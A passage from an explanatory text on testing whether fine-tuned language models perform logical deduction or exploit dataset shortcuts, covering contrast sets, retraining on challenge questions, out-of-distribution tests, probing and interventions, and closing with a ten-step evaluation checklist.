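| Tokenisation | Use the same vocabulary in questions that only require finding a stated fact |
| Length | Add irrelevant sentences to easy questions until they are as long as the hard ones |
| Ambiguous labels | Recompute the labels with a theorem prover, and check that readers interpret the sentences in the same way |
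| Questions that people also get wrong | Give people the same questions and instructions |

The first three checks keep the suspected cause but remove most of the need for inference. If a model still fails, poor inference probably isn't the reason. Some models also have a hard limit on input length. The models that Schlegel and colleagues tested accept at most 512 word pieces, so the researchers used no problems with more than 45 sentences. On a longer problem, a model could fail because it never received some of the premises.

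Human scores help with the last two causes. People did far better than T5-Large on RobustLR's contrast sets, for instance, so bad questions can't explain most of the model's drop in accuracy.

Geiger and colleagues used sentences from SNLI's training data and replaced words only with others that also appear there, so unfamiliar vocabulary can't explain BERT's 2.2% accuracy on the questions with "not". Its 94.4% accuracy on the questions without "not" shows that it had learned how the words were related.

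However, SNLI has only 38 examples with negation in both sentences, so training on it may not have required BERT to learn what "not" does in these questions. Adding MNLI, which has about 18,000 such examples, hardly changed the results, but those examples may not require the same kind of inference. Training a model on examples that do require it would test more directly whether the model can learn it.

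### Retraining on a few challenge questions

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed training a model further on a small number of questions from the challenge set it failed, then testing it again on both the original and the challenge questions. They distinguish three outcomes:

- The model now does well on both. The original training data probably lacked the right examples.
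- Neither score changes much. The model probably has a weakness that more examples of this kind don't fix.
- The original score falls. The two datasets probably conflict in some way, for example because one contains cues that the other lacks.

Researchers took two neural networks older than BERT, both trained on MNLI, and trained them further on examples from challenge sets. One set added "and true is true" to every hypothesis, and another added "and false is not true". After training on just 100 examples from either set, one of the networks recovered over 90% of the accuracy it had lost on that set. Neither network improved much on misspelled words.

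On a set of questions about numbers, the same network recovered completely after 100 examples, but its score on MNLI fell substantially. Liu and colleagues doubted that the network had learned arithmetic so quickly, and found that three simple rules were enough to get over 80% of the questions right. For instance, 35% of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those were labeled neutral.

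Even the first outcome is weaker evidence of learning than it looks. Every question in the "false is not true" set has the same added phrase, so a model can recover by ignoring that phrase, without learning anything about negation. The second outcome can also mislead, because a few hundred examples may be too few to reveal what a model can learn. T5, for example, learned hard satisfiability problems efficiently only after training on many simpler ones.

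*Diversify Your Datasets* (Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues, 2019) tested whether retraining teaches a general skill or only the regularities of the challenge set. The questions included pairs such as "There are 3 apples on the table" and "There are more than 2 apples on the table". After training on MNLI, BERT answered about 40% of the number questions correctly, and it did well after training on 10,000 more examples. By Liu and colleagues' reasoning, BERT had done poorly at first only because of a gap in MNLI.

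Rozen and colleagues then limited the training questions to numbers from 30 to 49. BERT did well on new questions with numbers in that range, but it stayed below 70% on numbers from 60 to 79 or from 200 to 299, even after 20,000 examples. They suggest that it had mostly memorised which number was larger in particular pairs.

The experiment doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that BERT has an inherent weakness with numbers. A range of only 20 numbers does little to make a model learn a general method. When the numbers ranged from 2 to 999, BERT was nearly perfect after 100,000 examples, which can cover at most about a tenth of the possible pairs. It may have learned something more general from the wider range.

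The method is still a clear improvement, because it changes one property at a time between the retraining and test questions. In another experiment, BERT learned that "I baked him a cake" entails "I baked a cake for him". It applied this pattern well to verbs it had not trained on, but less well to complex sentences after training on simple ones. A single retraining score would not have shown that difference.

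It is also important to repeat the original test after retraining, as results from Geiger and colleagues show. They retrained several models on questions with "not" and tested them on questions about different words. BERT's score on the new questions rose from 2.2% to 90.0%, while its SNLI score fell only from 90.8% to 90.5%. An older network scored 96.2% on the new questions, but its SNLI score fell from 87.9% to 56.9%. Every retraining question contained "not", so a model could have passed by learning to reverse its usual answer to any question, with or without "not". BERT's stable SNLI score makes this less likely for BERT.

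*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* reports the same trade-off for RoBERTa on questions about tables. Further training on 100 to 300 altered questions improved the model's scores on altered questions but lowered them on the original ones.

### Out-of-distribution tests that miss shortcuts

Testing a model on an existing dataset from another source is easier than building a contrast set, but that dataset may contain the same cues. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in question answering, where a model must find the answer in a passage.

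One study compared ten models fine-tuned on the SQuAD dataset, including T5-Large. For each of five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question, it split SQuAD's held-out questions by whether the shortcut works and measured how much lower each model's accuracy was on the questions where it fails. It then ranked the models by their average reliance on shortcuts and by their scores on five out-of-distribution datasets.

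If out-of-distribution scores reveal shortcuts, the rankings should be similar. The researchers measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. It was at least 0.75 for three of the datasets, but 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for NaturalQuestions, both far below the 0.70 for SQuAD's own held-out questions.

Ten models form 45 pairs, and each pair that two rankings order differently lowers τ by about 0.04. The advantage of the three better datasets over SQuAD could therefore be due to just a few pairs. The weakness of NaturalQuestions is much clearer, since its ranking differed from the shortcut ranking on almost half of the pairs. T5-Large scored highest on NaturalQuestions, yet three other models relied less on the shortcuts.

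Štefánik and colleagues also trained RoBERTa-Large on each dataset separately and tested it for the same shortcuts. Where a shortcut failed, accuracy fell by an average of 3.2% for the model trained on SQuAD and by 15% to 16% for the models trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA. TriviaQA and SearchQA therefore seem to encourage some of the same shortcuts as SQuAD, which could help a model that relies on them score well on SQuAD and the other two datasets.

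TriviaQA was one of the best datasets for exposing shortcuts, so a dataset can be useful for testing even if it is bad for training. The study covers only five shortcuts and no logic questions, but the same problem can arise with any existing dataset. Researchers should check that the cue they are worried about no longer predicts the right answer in the new test.

### Evidence from inside the model

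When two methods would give the same answers to every test question, researchers can look for further evidence by probing a model's internal states or intervening on them.

A probe is usually a small classifier that predicts something from a model's internal states, such as whether the theory proves a particular intermediate statement. Vompa and Tammet found that probes did this more accurately in their small deduction models when the models had more layers. We would expect this if the models were approximating forward chaining.

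Hou and colleagues found that LLaMA tended to be more accurate on ProofWriter questions when their probe could recover the steps of the proof (a correlation of 0.71). But after fine-tuning, LLaMA got every question with 24 statements right, even though the probe scored only 17 out of 100 at picking out the relevant statements. The probe alone can't show whether it missed the information or the model found the answers some other way.

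To find out whether a model uses such information, researchers have to intervene. The best example is again from Geiger and colleagues, who studied BERT after retraining it on questions with "not". They proposed that the retrained model first computes whether the new word is more general or more specific than the old one, then reverses the result if the sentence contains "not".

Probes could decode the relation between the two words at 34 of the 36 places examined, so they gave little indication of where BERT used it. The researchers then copied BERT's internal state at one place from one question to another. If BERT uses the relation stored there, its answer should reverse when the two questions have different relations and stay the same otherwise.

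They did this for about 7 million pairs of questions and found four groups, with 98, 63, 47 and 37 questions, in which every swap had the predicted effect. By their calculation, random effects would almost never produce even one group of more than 20. This is good evidence that BERT used the relation as an intermediate step for some questions. But the largest group contains less than 4% of the questions, and they didn't establish how BERT answered the rest.

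More recent work applies interventions to deduction. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) describes changing a fact or rule in the prompt so that the model's next written step should change. The researchers then copy activations between the model's runs on the two prompts to locate the parts that read facts, match them to a rule's conditions and select a rule. A model needs all three operations to perform forward chaining.

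Interventions need controls too, because one that damages a model's answers to every question reveals little about inference. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) notes that studies rarely check whether an intervention also damages answers to nearly identical questions that lack the relevant constraint. For deduction, the control would be a nearly identical question that doesn't need the rule.

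Vompa and Tammet also warn that a model may learn more than one algorithm, and that with a flexible enough method of matching internal states to steps, researchers can match any network to any algorithm, even if the network can't do the task. Researchers should therefore specify the steps in advance and keep the matching method simple.

### A checklist for a new dataset and model

1. State whether the questions use an open or closed world, compute the labels with a theorem prover, and have people answer a sample.
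2. Search the dataset for cues with partial-input baselines, counts over the whole problem, and measures of overlap between the theory and the query. Record how often each cue gives the right label.
3. Balance the strongest cues where possible, for example by drawing True and False queries from the same theory.
4. Fine-tune the model several times with different random seeds, and report its in-distribution accuracy for each label and reasoning depth.
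5. For each remaining cue, compare accuracy where the cue is right with accuracy where it is wrong. Make sure that the second group is large enough and has a similar mix of labels and depths.
6. Build contrast sets in which the label changes but the cue doesn't, and score them by pairs. Add logical paraphrases, and count a pair only if both answers are correct.
7. Test the model on questions from a different generator or source, after checking that the known cues fail there.
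8. If the model fails, check for problems with format, tokenisation, length and labels, and compare its score with people's.
9. Retrain it on some of the questions it failed. Test it on new questions that differ from these in one property at a time, and repeat the original test.
10. If it passes everything so far, specify the intermediate steps it should be using and intervene on them, with control questions that don't need those steps.
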